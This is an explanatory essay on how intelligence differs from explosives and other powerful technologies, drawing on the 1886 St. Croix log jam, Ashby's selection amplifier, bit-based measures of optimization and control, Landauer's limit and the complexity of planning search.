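# How Intelligence Differs from Other Powerful Technologies

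## How can intelligence be compared with explosives or chemistry?

Explosives, engines and chemical processes give people power by making physical effects larger. A common view among people who write about artificial intelligence (AI) is that intelligence gives power differently, by picking out the few actions, from a vast number of possible ones, that lead to a chosen outcome. Nineteenth-century loggers on the St. Croix River, between Minnesota and Wisconsin, used both kinds of power. They floated pine trunks downstream to the sawmills, and where the river narrowed or bent, the trunks sometimes locked together and dammed it. If the jam was small, log drivers looked for the key logs, the few that held the rest in place, and prised them loose so that the current carried off the pile. In June 1886 a jam formed that was too big for this, with at least 125 million board feet of timber in a heap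 almost 70 feet high. Crews used steamboats, steam engines and horses to haul at the logs. On 2 July they set off a 24-pound dynamite bomb, which sent a million feet of logs down the river and shifted another 15 million.

A log driver cleared a small jam mostly by choosing which log to pull, while dynamite moved the logs by supplying energy. Both methods required some choice and some energy, since the driver needed strong arms to work on wet timber and somebody had to decide where to put the dynamite. Most of what people get done combines the two. The question is whether deciding differs in kind from supplying energy or is simply another source of power.

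### Three different kinds of thing

Dynamite is a substance that people can weigh, store and sell, and exploding it uses it up. Chemistry is a body of knowledge and techniques. People can write it down, teach it and apply it repeatedly without using it up, but it has no effect until someone applies it. Intelligence is an ability that its holder can use on many tasks, and it cannot exist apart from a holder.

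A capacity can be defined by what it does. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that AI more capable than humans would probably be fatal to humanity, define intelligence this way in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They note that a rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster's muscles have almost nothing in common inside, but all are engines because they turn some other form of energy into motion. By the same reasoning, anything that does the work of intelligence is intelligent, however it works inside.

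Chemistry is a science, so its counterpart would be a science of intelligence, and intelligence can exist long before that science does. In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, Yudkowsky and Soares observe that people used fire without understanding combustion, and they think engineers are building intelligent machines with similarly little understanding. An AI system is a little harder to classify because it is an artefact, a program that runs on chips and that a company can copy and sell. If it is intelligent, then intelligence is a capacity it has, as strength is a capacity of a draught horse.

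Dynamite has few uses and intelligence has many, but some of that difference is expected when comparing a substance with a capacity. Muscular strength is also a capacity, and people can use it to lift a log, a child or a cannonball. A fair comparison has to show something about intelligence that is not true of capacities in general.

Some well-known comparisons between AI and explosives avoid this difficulty because they concern historical consequences or sudden progress, not how an explosive or a mind gets its results. *Intelligence Primer* (Sloss and Fezer, 2025) sets AI beside the Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion, and the Newcomen engine, an early steam engine, as the possible start of a new age. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, by the research group AI Impacts, considers whether AI might leap ahead as explosives did when nuclear weapons arrived. It traces that leap to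 the move from chemical to nuclear chain reactions, two natural sources of energy on very different scales with nothing in between, and finds no obvious equivalent in AI.

### Power, paths and plans

Power is the ability to bring about effects one chooses, whether through skill, tools, money, authority or numbers. Having an impact one didn't choose is not power. Shortly before the great log jam, a hermit called Robert Davidson blew up a dam on the Clam River, a tributary of the St. Croix, because he said it interfered with his meadows. The water he released, together with heavy rain and the opening of other dams, carried a mass of stranded logs down to the bend where they stuck. More than a hundred companies owned timber in that jam, but Davidson's stated reason for blowing up the dam had nothing to do with them.

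Dynamite is a physical amplifier, a device or substance that uses a small input of energy to release or direct a much larger amount. Lighting the fuse takes very little energy compared with what the explosion releases. A gun and the valve that lets steam into an engine work on the same principle.

A causal path is a sequence of events, each causing the next, that leads from an action to an outcome. The loggers eventually found a good one for preventing jams. In 1890, at a cost of almost $250,000, they finished a dam upstream of the bend where the 1886 jam had formed. The dam let them hold back both water and logs and release them at a rate the river could carry. This prevented jams at the bend without anyone at the dam having to touch the logs there, and the St. Croix had no more log jams.

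Planning is finding such a path before acting, by working through possible sequences of actions until one leads to the aim. *A Theory of Intelligences* (Hochberg, 2024) describes it as splitting a complex goal into a series of subgoals, and distinguishes it from "solving", which deals with each piece as it comes up. Hochberg allows that solving alone is sometimes enough. A log driver who is quick with a pole may never need a plan, but building a dam requires one, however quick the driver is.

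Planning needs a model, a representation in which the planner can try out actions without performing them. It might be a map, a set of equations, or a mental picture of how a river behaves in spring. Sloss and Fezer treat this as central, and describe intelligence as simulating the past and future to plan actions that succeed and spot errors beforehand. A planner who finds a dam's flaws on paper loses only an afternoon. But if the model leaves something out, a plan that works perfectly in it can still fail on the real river.

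### What counts as intelligence

No definition of intelligence has won general agreement. According to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected and examined more than 70 definitions before settling on their own. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they wrote that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is any situation or task it might face. The wide range matters because Legg and Hutter had in mind an ability to cope with possibilities that nobody could wholly foresee. A lift that always stops at the right floor achieves its goal, but only in one setting that its builders knew completely. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* describes the same idea as a "very general and flexible capacity to succeed".

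Researchers often define intelligence in terms of goals. One entry in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) reads, in full, "Achieving complex goals in complex environments". Pei Wang's 2019 definition, which *On the universal definition of intelligence* also discusses, puts more weight on adapting to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources than on achieving goals.

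Yudkowsky and Soares divide the work of intelligence into prediction, which is anticipating what will happen, and steering, which is choosing actions that lead to a preferred outcome. Either ability can be limited to a narrow domain. For example, the stock market predicts short-term share prices better than nearly any individual, and the chess program Stockfish steers a chessboard towards checkmate better than any human.

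They separate prediction from steering because prediction has an objective measure. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of a blue sky. If her reward equals the probability she gave to whatever then happens, she does best by exaggerating, since a claim of 100 per cent earns her 0.8 on average and an honest 80 per cent earns 0.68. If her reward is the logarithm of that probability, she does best by being honest, because the penalty for calling an event impossible and then seeing it happen has no limit. Other scoring rules also reward honesty, but only the logarithm gives the same total whether she forecasts the colour of the sky and the wetness of the ground as one question or as two. The probability of both together is one probability multiplied by another, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Steering has no comparable score that works for everyone,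 because the grader must first know what the system is trying to achieve.

The choice between these definitions affects the later argument about intelligence and power. Legg and Hutter's definition, the ability to achieve goals in many environments, is nearly the definition of power, the ability to bring about effects one chooses. Anyone who starts from it has therefore partly assumed that more intelligence brings more power before looking at any evidence. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel admitted in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026) that he had "basically defined intelligence as power". Defining intelligence as prediction plus steering also ties it to power, but less closely, because a judge can give two chess players the same pieces and compare how well they steer, which keeps the pieces out of the definition. The plainer definition, working out which actions will bring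 about an aim, separates intelligence from power further, since a log driver may know exactly how to break a jam but have neither a pole nor a stick of dynamite.

Talk of "more" intelligence also assumes a single scale, which some philosophers doubt exists. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject linear models of intelligence and expect AI to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others.

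### Five separate claims

When people say that intelligence is unlike other sources of power, they may mean any of the following:

1. Intelligence selects, where other technologies amplify.
2. Intelligence has no fixed use.
3. Intelligence produced the other technologies.
4. More intelligence brings more power.
5. AI is the first technology to possess intelligence.

Everything on the list except the statement about AI comes from *The Power of Intelligence*, a short 2007 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, written by its co-founder Yudkowsky. The essay covers these points quickly, and they are easier to assess one at a time.

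Some writers describe intelligence as a process of selection. Yudkowsky credits the brain with a power "to search paths through the great web of causality", and half a century earlier the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby compared amplifying selection with what a steam engine does for muscle. Hochberg notes that gases, liquids and solids react according to physical laws but set no goals and cannot choose among alternative paths, though he is willing to credit them with a most rudimentary intelligence. *Belief in Intelligence* uses chess as an example. An onlooker who knows where the world champion Garry Kasparov is trying to steer the game can predict that he will beat a weaker opponent, even without knowing which moves he will make. Predicting what dynamite will do requires no such knowledge of aims.

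Intelligence has a wider range of uses than explosives do. Dynamite breaks things apart, whoever lights it, whereas Yudkowsky writes of intelligence that "one trick cured smallpox and built airplanes and cultivated wheat and tamed fire". His sentence can also be read as a historical claim that intelligence produced the aeroplanes and the wheat fields. That is a separate claim, because a capacity could be useful for almost anything and still have played a modest part in producing the tools people now own, if most of them came about in some other way.

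The claim about power is that more intelligence should bring more power. The writer David Chapman describes the usual argument for this in *Better without AI*, though he disputes it. The argument is that humans are more powerful than chimpanzees, in ways chimpanzees cannot imagine, because humans are more intelligent, so something more intelligent than humans would be unimaginably more powerful than us.

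These claims are easy to confuse. When people say that intelligence is no match for a gun, Yudkowsky replies that they speak "as if guns had grown on trees". The objection is about whether a clever, unarmed person can beat an armed one, while his reply is about where weapons come from. Both could be right, because a species can be intelligent enough to invent guns even if many of its clever members would lose to an armed opponent.

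Of the five claims, only the one about AI concerns a particular technology. Its best-known advocate is the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who has called AI "the first technology in history that can make decisions" and invent ideas by itself. Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* reports that at Davos in January 2026 he compared it to "a knife that can decide by itself" whether to cut salad or commit murder. Anoush Margaryan, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, had already disputed his view in *AI is not an agent* (2025). She defines an agent as something that acts with forethought and intention and can reflect on what it does. She argues that machines currently can do none of this, so AI is an advanced tool that should stay under human control. Her argument leaves open whether a tool could do what intelligence does without being an agent in her sense.

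## What does an explosive amplify, and what does intelligence amplify?

Engineers can amplify selection as well as energy, and they measure energy in joules and selection in bits. The claim that intelligence selects while other technologies amplify therefore doesn't contrast two unrelated activities.

### Stored energy and a small trigger

An explosive already contains the energy it will release. Each molecule of nitroglycerine, the active ingredient of dynamite, contains carbon and hydrogen as well as the oxygen needed to burn them. The atoms would hold less energy if they regrouped into carbon dioxide, water vapour and nitrogen, but breaking their existing bonds first takes energy. A blasting cap, a small tube of more sensitive explosive, supplies that energy through a shock wave. The first molecules to react release more energy than it took to set them off, the surplus sets off their neighbours,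 and the reaction crosses the charge in well under a thousandth of a second.

A common blasting cap holds about a gram of explosive, and the St. Croix loggers' 24-pound bomb held nearly 11,000 grams. Explosives differ in energy per gram by only a few times, so the bomb released roughly ten thousand times as much energy as a cap of that size. At the conventional figure for TNT of 4,184 joules per gram, 24 pounds releases about 45 million joules, less than a litre and a half of petrol releases when it burns. Dynamite can move logs that burning petrol would only scorch because it releases its energy almost at once.

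The gain depends on how much dynamite the cap sets off. The same cap would set off 240 pounds as readily as 24, making the gain ten times larger, whereas a stronger cap would add almost nothing to the blast. The trigger determines whether and when the blast happens, but its size depends on the charge. By contrast, the load a lever lifts depends on how hard somebody pushes. The expanding gas from an explosion pushes on everything around it, so a bomb that frees a log jam could just as easily destroy a sawmill. Any purpose the explosion serves comes from the people who chose the place, the amount and the time.

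Robert Mayer, a German physician who helped discover the conservation of energy, thought about triggers late in life. In 1842, he had started from the premise that a cause matches its effect and that nothing comes from nothing, according to EBSCO's *Julius Robert von Mayer*. In the translation on the reference site Cosmovisions, a cause c that produces an equal effect e ceases to exist in doing so: "c has become e". A falling stone that warms the ground fits this rule, but a spark that explodes a tank of hydrogen and oxygen doesn't seem to, because the explosion is vastly larger than the spark.

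In his 1876 essay *Über Auslösung* ("On Release"), Mayer wrote that many natural processes begin only when an impulse sets them off, and that the impulse is not proportional to its effect. When a spark ignites an explosive gas, energy is still conserved, because the spark only releases chemical energy that was already in the gas. Mayer extended the idea to living bodies, in which a nerve releases the work of a muscle. But he thought release could not be calculated, because he saw it as a matter of quality, not quantity.

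### Ashby's amplifier for selection

Eighty years later, Ashby found a way to measure what the person at the trigger contributes: a choice. In "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier" (1956), reprinted in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, he compared modern people facing hard social and economic problems with Romans facing a load too heavy to lift. The great gain in strength came from James Watt's steam engine, which let people use the energy in fuel, rather than from breeding stronger slaves, as the Romans may have imagined. Ashby estimated that a workman in the 1950s had a thousand horsepower available, although his muscles supplied only about a tenth of one. A device that amplified intelligence by the same ratio, ten thousand to one, would give its user an IQ of a million. An IQ of a million means little, because IQ ranks people against one another, but Ashby meant the comparison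 with Watt seriously.

He expected readers to object that a machine can select only what its designer built it to select, and so can never outdo him. He replied that medieval engineers must often have said something similar about levers and pulleys, that no machine can give out more work than a man puts in. Yet a stoker shovelling coal keeps a whole factory turning without breaking any law of physics, because the process has two stages. In the first, the stoker lifts coal into the furnace, using only the energy of his arms. In the second, the coal burns and its chemical energy drives the engine. Each stage conserves energy, but the energy spent lifting the coal doesn't determine how much it releases when it burns, so a little energy can bring a lot into action.

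To amplify thought in the same way, Ashby chose to amplify selection, because possible answers are easy to produce. A child doodling at random could write cos²x + sin²x = 1. If each of its 13 symbols could have been any of 50 characters, the equation is one possibility among about 2⁷³. Ashby calculated that the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, if their left and right turns are read as a code, produce this equation more than 100,000 times a second. They also produce every false equation of the same length, and nothing in the collisions marks the true one. Ashby observed that a child who learns some mathematics writes fewer equations, because she stops writing the false ones.

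The size of a selection depends on the set as well as on the thing chosen, and it can be measured in bits, with each bit halving the options. Ashby imagines wanting a plumber and knowing only two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green is a selection of 1 bit. His secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 others in the telephone directory, which is a selection of about 15.6 bits. Both have selected the same plumber, but his 1-bit choice led to her 15.6-bit one. A gardener does something similar when he picks a sieve and lets it separate the stones from the soil, and so do company directors when they appoint a personnel manager to choose the rest of the staff.

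The secretary's extra bits came from the directory, whose compiler had already paired every name with a number. Her selection draws on that store much as the furnace draws on coal. Ashby's own machine, the Homeostat, shows that a machine doesn't need a store of ready answers if it can test its attempts. It had four linked boxes, each with a needle, and it came to rest only when all four needles were stable at their central positions. If a bystander scrambled the settings, the machine tried others from about 300,000 that Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers, until the needles settled. Ashby had built in the test for success without working out which settings would pass it. The method is slow when there are many possibilities, and the second half of his paper covers ways to shorten the search.

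An amplifier turns a small amount of something into a large amount of the same thing. Dynamite does this with energy and, if Ashby was right, a directory or a Homeostat does it with selection. It would then be misleading to say that intelligence selects where other technologies amplify. The useful contrast would be between energy and selection, and it depends largely on whether selection is a quantity that people can measure.

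### Steering measured in bits

Counting options works for telephone numbers, where one is right and the rest are wrong. Most outcomes are better or worse by degrees. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) extends the count to such cases. It needs a ranking of outcomes, from most to least preferred, and a way of counting them. The score is then:

*bits of steering = log₂ (all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)*

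Suppose a jam contains 1,024 logs, and only one of them will free the rest when pulled. A driver who pulls that log has hit a target of 1 in 1,024 and scores 10 bits. If any of four logs would have freed the jam, the target is four times as large and he scores 8 bits. Hitting a one-in-a-million target scores about 20 bits, and a one-in-a-trillion target about 40. Because the score is a logarithm, separate successes add up, so a driver who frees two jams that each have a single key log scores 20 bits in all.

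An explosion by itself has no score for steering, because dynamite has no preferences about the outcome. When demolition engineers drop a chimney in the one direction that spares the neighbouring houses, their score depends on how few of the possible falls would have been as good. Someone who wanted to keep the chimney would rank the same fall near the bottom, so by their preferences it would score almost nothing.

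The score depends heavily on how people count outcomes. If the only two outcomes are "jam" and "no jam", freeing the river scores 1 bit however hard it was. If every arrangement of thousands of logs along the river counts as a separate outcome, most arrangements contain no jam, so freeing the river scores close to zero. A third way is to weight each outcome by its chance of happening if nobody intervened. If the jam would have stayed put 999 times in a thousand, breaking it scores about 10 bits. Yudkowsky's description comes closest to this third way, since he treats the score as measuring how surprising the result would be if nothing were steering towards it.

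Even then, someone has to specify what would have happened otherwise, and that choice can decide who gets the credit. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, which compares several rival scores, describes a case in which nearly all the expected benefit comes from avoiding the worst outcome. If the worst outcome was never going to happen, a system gets no credit for whatever else it achieves. A similar difficulty arises in measuring how much a dam-keeper steers when her dam prevents every jam. She steers a great deal if the baseline is a river with no dam, but she may hardly steer at all if it is the same dam left to run by itself.

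Readers commenting on *Measuring Optimization Power* raised another difficulty by asking what distinguishes intelligence from wealth and power, which also let people reach unlikely goals. A tycoon who wants a house on a particular hill, for example, can buy one. One commenter answered that wealth is a way of outsourcing intelligence, since the buyer of a phone pays engineers to design it. That is often true, but money also buys land, labour and fuel. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't equate intelligence with raw bits of steering in an arbitrary domain, and his post ends by defining it as "efficient cross-domain optimization".

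The word "efficient" matters because the number of bits alone doesn't distinguish brute search from reasoning. A thief who opens a four-digit lock by trying all 10,000 codes scores the same 13.3 bits as one who works out the code from the owner's birthday. A commenter complained that the measure ignores the number of trials and mostly reflects the size of the problem. Dividing the bits by the time, money or attempts they took would separate the two thieves, but people would have to agree on how to weigh each resource and whose effort to count. Yudkowsky notes that the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue did their work once, while the program had to find good moves afresh in every game.

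These objections rule out the score as a measure of intelligence, but they are weaker against it as a measure of selection. Once people have fixed the outcomes, the ranking and the baseline, these determine the number of bits, which measures how narrow a target somebody or something hit, regardless of whether the hit came from insight, money or stubbornness.

### What one bit of information can buy

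A thief who knows the code opens the lock on the first try, which suggests that information can replace search. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), Touchette and Lloyd proved a limit on how much a controller can gain from information. A controller is anything that acts on a system to bring it into a chosen state, such as a thermostat or a pilot.

They measure uncertainty about the system by its entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible state. When all the states are equally likely, this is just the number of halvings that leave one: eight equally likely states make 3 bits. A controller that works will bring the system from many possible starting states into a few final ones, so the entropy falls. Touchette and Lloyd call this a prerequisite for control and not the whole of it, since a pilot who reliably flies into the same mountain has also removed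 a good deal of uncertainty. The theorem says:

*uncertainty removed ≤ the most that a blind controller could remove + information gathered*

A blind controller acts without observing the system. The information gathered is the amount by which the observation reduces uncertainty about the starting state.

A dam with a single sluice gate is a simple example, equivalent to one that Touchette and Lloyd use. The gate is equally likely to be open or shut, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty about its position. The keeper wants it shut and has a button that reverses its position. If she presses the button without looking, an open gate closes and a shut gate opens, so the chances remain equal. They also remain equal if she leaves the button alone, so she can't remove any uncertainty without looking. If she looks, she gains 1 bit of information and can press the button only when the gate is open, so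 the gate always ends up shut. That 1 bit of information has removed 1 bit of uncertainty, the most the theorem allows.

The keeper learns less from her glance when there is fog. Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004) analyses controllers whose sensors sometimes err. If the keeper misreads the gate 11 per cent of the time, her glance supplies only half a bit of information. She then leaves the gate open 11 per cent of the time, so half a bit of uncertainty remains.

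If she instead had a lever that forced the gate shut from either position, she could remove the whole bit with her eyes closed. The theorem includes a term for blind control to account for such cases. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, an introduction to the theorem, compares ear plugs with noise-cancelling headphones. Ear plugs dampen sound without measuring it, while the headphones measure the incoming sound and play its inverse, so they can block far more noise and can let voices through.

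In the proof, once the keeper has looked, she is in the same position as a blind controller who faces a narrower range of starting states. She can remove no more of the remaining uncertainty than the best blind controller could. Looking has already reduced her uncertainty by the amount of information she gathered, and the limit is the sum of these two reductions. Someone who doesn't know what she saw will be at least as uncertain about the final state as she is, so the reduction for them can be no larger than hers.

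Under the theorem, each bit of information gives a controller at most one more bit of control than the best a blind controller could achieve from any starting position, including easier ones than the one actually faced. A common summary, that each bit of information gives at most one further bit of control, leaves out those easier starting positions. *Proof Explained* uses a game to show why they matter. A computer picks a string of five binary digits, and a player enters a string of her own. If they match, the computer outputs 00000. If they don't, it outputs one of the other 31 strings at random. Suppose the computer chooses between two strings with equal chance. A player who can see the choice always matches it, so the 1 bit of uncertainty falls to zero. A blind player matches it half the time and ends with about 3.5 bits of uncertainty, more than there was at the start. A single bit of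 information therefore makes a difference of about 3.5 bits between two players in the same situation.

The theorem still holds, because a blind player could avoid any loss if the computer always chose the same string. The blind term is therefore zero, and the player who could see used 1 bit to remove 1 bit. But the theorem's limit is more modest than it sounds, because a little information can help much more than its size suggests when it prevents serious mistakes.

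A bit of information can also reduce uncertainty by less than a bit. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* describes a gentler version of the game, in which the computer picks among all 32 strings and a wrong guess leaves its string unchanged. The player starts with 5 bits of uncertainty. She can reduce this to 4.94 bits without seeing any digits, to 4.85 by seeing the first digit, and to 2.83 by seeing four. The fifth digit removes the remaining uncertainty because she no longer has to guess. The limit applies to the total, and individual digits can contribute much more or much less than a bit each. A player could also see all five digits and still fail by entering the opposite string.

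The same limit applies to gases and living cells. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined a demon that sorts the molecules of a gas by watching them. *Do-Divergence* applies a related theorem to this demon and shows that, to get *n* molecules into one half of a container, its actions must carry at least *n* bits of information about where the molecules were. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) discusses Touchette and Lloyd's result alongside work on living cells, in which the number of signalling events limits how steady a cell can keep its quantities of various molecules. Effort alone doesn't let a demon or a cell select well; it also needs information about what it is acting on, or a mechanism that works without that information.

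### Passwords and other triggers

Touchette and Lloyd measure steering by the uncertainty it removes. Another measure is the range of outcomes a system can bring about on request. John Wentworth's *How Many Bits Of Optimization Can One Bit Of Observation Unlock* defines this as how much an onlooker could learn about a randomly assigned goal from the outcome alone. A system that can reliably produce whichever of eight results its goal calls for has 3 bits of steering. Wentworth conjectured that each observed bit would add at most one bit on this measure too, but he then accepted a counterexample.

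Suppose a channel can carry a million-bit message but is locked with a random 50-bit password. A sender who doesn't know the password has a one in 2⁵⁰ chance of guessing it, about one in a quadrillion, and so transmits about a billionth of a bit on average. A sender who knows it can transmit all million bits, so 50 bits of information add about a million bits of steering. This shows that no one-for-one rule covers steering in general. It doesn't contradict Touchette and Lloyd, who were measuring something else.

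Like a blasting cap, a 50-bit password is small but releases something much larger, and it does nothing without a store that somebody or something has already prepared. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, a response to Wentworth, makes this point about bank accounts, safes and nuclear codes, where knowledge has a disproportionate effect because the world is already set up for it. A commenter on that piece adds that building a switch that leaves the future only two paths took far more steering than flipping it later. The stoker's coal, the secretary's directory and the bank's computers are all stores of this sort.

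So one person's score can include a lot of selection that other people did. The response to Wentworth tries to count everything, including knowledge of the rules that determine how the world will react. In its simplified model, this knowledge always exceeds the steering it makes possible, if the knowledge is written out in full. But rules are often regular enough to state briefly, and the author doubts that the inequality always holds when people can compress them. For example, an engineer who knows a short law of physics can apply it to every bridge she builds.

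### The energy cost of selection

Selecting uses energy as well as information. *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* explains that anything that steers can lower the entropy of one part of the world only if entropy rises by at least as much elsewhere. In Yudkowsky's example, somebody forces a switch that might be in either of two positions into the right one. The second law of thermodynamics then requires at least 1 bit of entropy to go somewhere else, perhaps as a photon of waste heat. Nobody cares about the photon, and he argues that steering is possible only because people care about some parts of the world more than others.

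The physicist Rolf Landauer found that erasing 1 bit of information must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Myrvold (2024) derives the limit using an ideal gas in *A Simple Derivation of the Landauer Bound*. The limit applies to any step that merges two possible states into one, so it applies to the lever that forces the sluice gate shut. It does not apply to the button that reverses the gate, because each final position corresponds to exactly one starting position, and a second press would undo the first. But the keeper has to look at the gate to use the button, and her memory then holds the bit. Clearing that bit to make room for the next observation releases at least the heat Landauer calculated.

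This minimum is tiny compared with the energy in explosives. A gram of TNT releases enough energy to meet it for more than 10²⁴ bits, while a one-in-a-million selection needs only about 20 bits. Real selectors use far more than the minimum. A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so if a log driver studies a jam for an hour, his brain uses about 72,000 joules, as much energy as 17 grams of TNT release. That is still only about a six-hundredth of the energy in the 1886 bomb.

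Landauer's figure gives the minimum energy needed per bit of selection, but it doesn't provide a way to convert between bits and energy, because it doesn't determine how much energy the selection will direct. A 10-bit choice might move a teaspoon or open a dam. The energy of a blast also doesn't determine how narrow a target it hits, since the same 24 pounds of dynamite could clear a channel or sink a steamboat.

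Energy and selection can partly substitute for each other. A bigger charge works from more places, so whoever sets it can be less exact about where it goes, and a log driver who finds the key log needs much less force. But the St. Croix bomb left most of the jam in place, and a driver who found the key log still had to pull it out.

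## How does planning find a causal path to an outcome?

A log driver freeing a small jam only has to choose which log to pull. Most outcomes people want take a sequence of actions, and each extra action multiplies the number of possible sequences. Planning is useful because it can find a good sequence without checking all the others.

### Working forward and working backward

Researchers in artificial intelligence describe a planning problem by its states, its actions and its goal. A state is one way the world could be at a given moment. An action turns one state into another, and the goal is the state, or group of states, that the plan is meant to reach.

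Some birds can solve small problems of this kind. In *The Brain's Connective Core and its Role in Animal Cognition*, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan describes an experiment by Bird and Emery in which a bird had to drop a small stone down a narrow tube to open a trapdoor. It had no small stone, but it could get one by dropping a large stone down a wide tube. A planner can work forward from what it can do now, finding that dropping the large stone gives it a small one, which fits the narrow tube. It can also work backward from the goal. Opening the trapdoor takes a small stone, which it can get by using the large stone it already has.

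A planner can work forward from the present or backward from the goal, and the better direction is usually the one with fewer choices. A visitor to a strange city may have dozens of streets to choose from, but if only one road leads into the airport, it is easier to plan the route backward from there. A chess player mostly works forward, because she has one present position and a vast number of possible checkmates. Shanahan thinks animals probably combine the two, because they can usually see both the tools and the food before they act. He counts a success as planning only if the animal manages it the first time, without luck or a lot of trial and error, because after that it can simply repeat what worked.

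The bird's problem was easy because it had few options. A planner with *b* options at each of *d* steps faces *b*ᵈ possible sequences. With 10 options at each of 12 steps, that is 10¹², or a trillion. A computer checking a million sequences a second would take eleven and a half days to check them all, and with 20 steps it would take about three million years. Faster computers help little, because one ten times as fast can handle only one more step in the same time.

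People are far slower than computers at this. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, a 2026 review by Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, describes brain recordings that suggest people take about 0.8 seconds to imagine each future state. At that rate, someone would need about ten seconds to imagine a 12-step sequence and about 300,000 years to imagine a trillion such sequences. The review also describes faster patterns of brain activity, with as little as 0.04 seconds between steps, at which the search would still take about 15,000 years.

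Searching from both ends greatly reduces the number of routes to check. If the planner works six steps forward from the start and six steps backward from the goal, with 10 options at each step, she has only two million half-routes to examine. She then needs to find a state that appears in both sets. This works only if she knows exactly what the goal looks like and can tell which actions would lead to it.

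### Splitting the path into parts

Subgoals reduce the search further. Suppose the planner knows two states that her route must pass through, one after the fourth step and one after the eighth. She now has three separate problems of four steps each. Each problem has 10,000 possible sequences, so she has at most 30,000 to check in total instead of a trillion. Without the subgoals, any beginning could go with any middle and any end, which gives 10,000 × 10,000 × 10,000 sequences.

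She may not know the two subgoals exactly. If she has 100 candidates for each, she can search four steps from the start, then four steps from every candidate at each stage. That comes to about two million sequences, which is still only 1/500,000 of a trillion. But if the right states are missing from her lists, she will search all of these sequences without finding a path to the outcome.

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), illustrated the value of partial progress with a safe. Its lock has ten dials, each with a hundred settings, so there are 100¹⁰ combinations. A thief trying them blindly would expect to go through about half, or fifty billion billion, which would take about 1.6 trillion years at one a second. But if the safe is defective and each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting, the thief can solve the dials one at a time.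 He then needs about 50 tries for each dial, or 500 in all, which takes a little over eight minutes.

The thief would still save most of the work if the lock clicked only when a neighbouring pair of dials was right. He would need about 5,000 tries for each of the five pairs, or 25,000 altogether. Many real locks have a different weakness. They tolerate errors of a couple of digits, so a safecracker need try only every fifth number. On Simon's safe this would cut the combinations about ten-million-fold, to 10 trillion, but a blind search would still take more than 160,000 years on average, because without clicks the thief must get every dial right at once.

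He could also use explosives. A charge big enough to blow the door off works whether the lock has one dial or ten, because the blast bypasses the combination. But the thief has to supply enough energy to break the door, and the blast may destroy what he came for. On the television programme *MythBusters*, an explosive set off inside a water-filled safe removed the door and destroyed the contents. Many modern safes also contain relockers, which jam the bolts when somebody uses too much force. And the thief needs another charge for the next safe, whereas he can reuse a combination to open the same safe.

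Ashby had made a similar calculation six years before Simon, in the paper on amplifying intelligence reprinted in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*. He imagined a problem with a thousand components and a hundred possibilities for each. Testing all 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations at one a second would take about 10¹⁹⁹³ years. A device that tested a million every microsecond would reduce this to about 10¹⁹⁸¹ years, which Ashby called practically no change at all. But if the solver could settle each component separately, it would need at most 100,000 tests, which would take a little over a day at one a second.

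Both examples depend on a problem that can be divided into separate parts, but many real problems can be divided only roughly. Simon describes a building with thick walls between its rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room even out within hours, while the rooms take days to reach the temperature of the whole building. Someone planning for the afternoon can therefore treat each room separately, but over a week they would have to account for heat moving between rooms. Simon calls such systems nearly decomposable. He notes that they are a tiny share of all imaginable systems but are common in nature and in human organisations.

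Search is also easier where small changes have small effects, because the planner can tell whether she is getting closer. In Ashby's example, engineers can often improve an aircraft wing by adjusting it a little at a time. This method fails at certain critical speeds, where a slight change makes the air behave quite differently. Chess is difficult for the same reason, since moving a rook one more square can turn a winning position into a losing one. Ashby thought this made chess a misleading test for a mechanical brain, because gradual change is more common outside the game.

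None of this explains how a planner thinks of a useful subgoal. Shanahan discusses Betty, a crow that needed to lift a bucket of food out of a tube and had only a straight piece of wire. She bent the wire into a hook. A person could split "get food" into "get a tool" and "retrieve the bucket", and then split "get a tool" into "pick up the wire" and "bend it". Researchers call this hierarchical planning. But Betty had no hook in front of her to give her the idea, and no sign that bending things had anything to do with getting food. In later tests with a similar task, four-year-old children consistently failed and eight-year-olds typically succeeded.

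Shanahan doubts that a brain could find such an idea by checking all the less obvious possibilities one at a time. He suggests that many brain processes compete and combine in parallel until one combination dominates, though he admits that part of this account sounds "somewhat fanciful". Simon's answer was that experience lets somebody who has solved a similar problem skip most of the search by trying the same route again, or one like it. That explains most everyday subgoals better than it explains Betty's hook.

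### Searching in a model

A planner can also save effort by searching in a model instead of the world. Ashby's example is the discovery of Neptune. By the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from its predicted orbit, and one possible reason was the pull of an unknown planet. Finding it by sweeping the sky with a telescope might have taken a lifetime. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England instead calculated where such a planet would have to be. In September 1846 astronomers in Berlin pointed their telescope at Le Verrier's position and found Neptune the same night.

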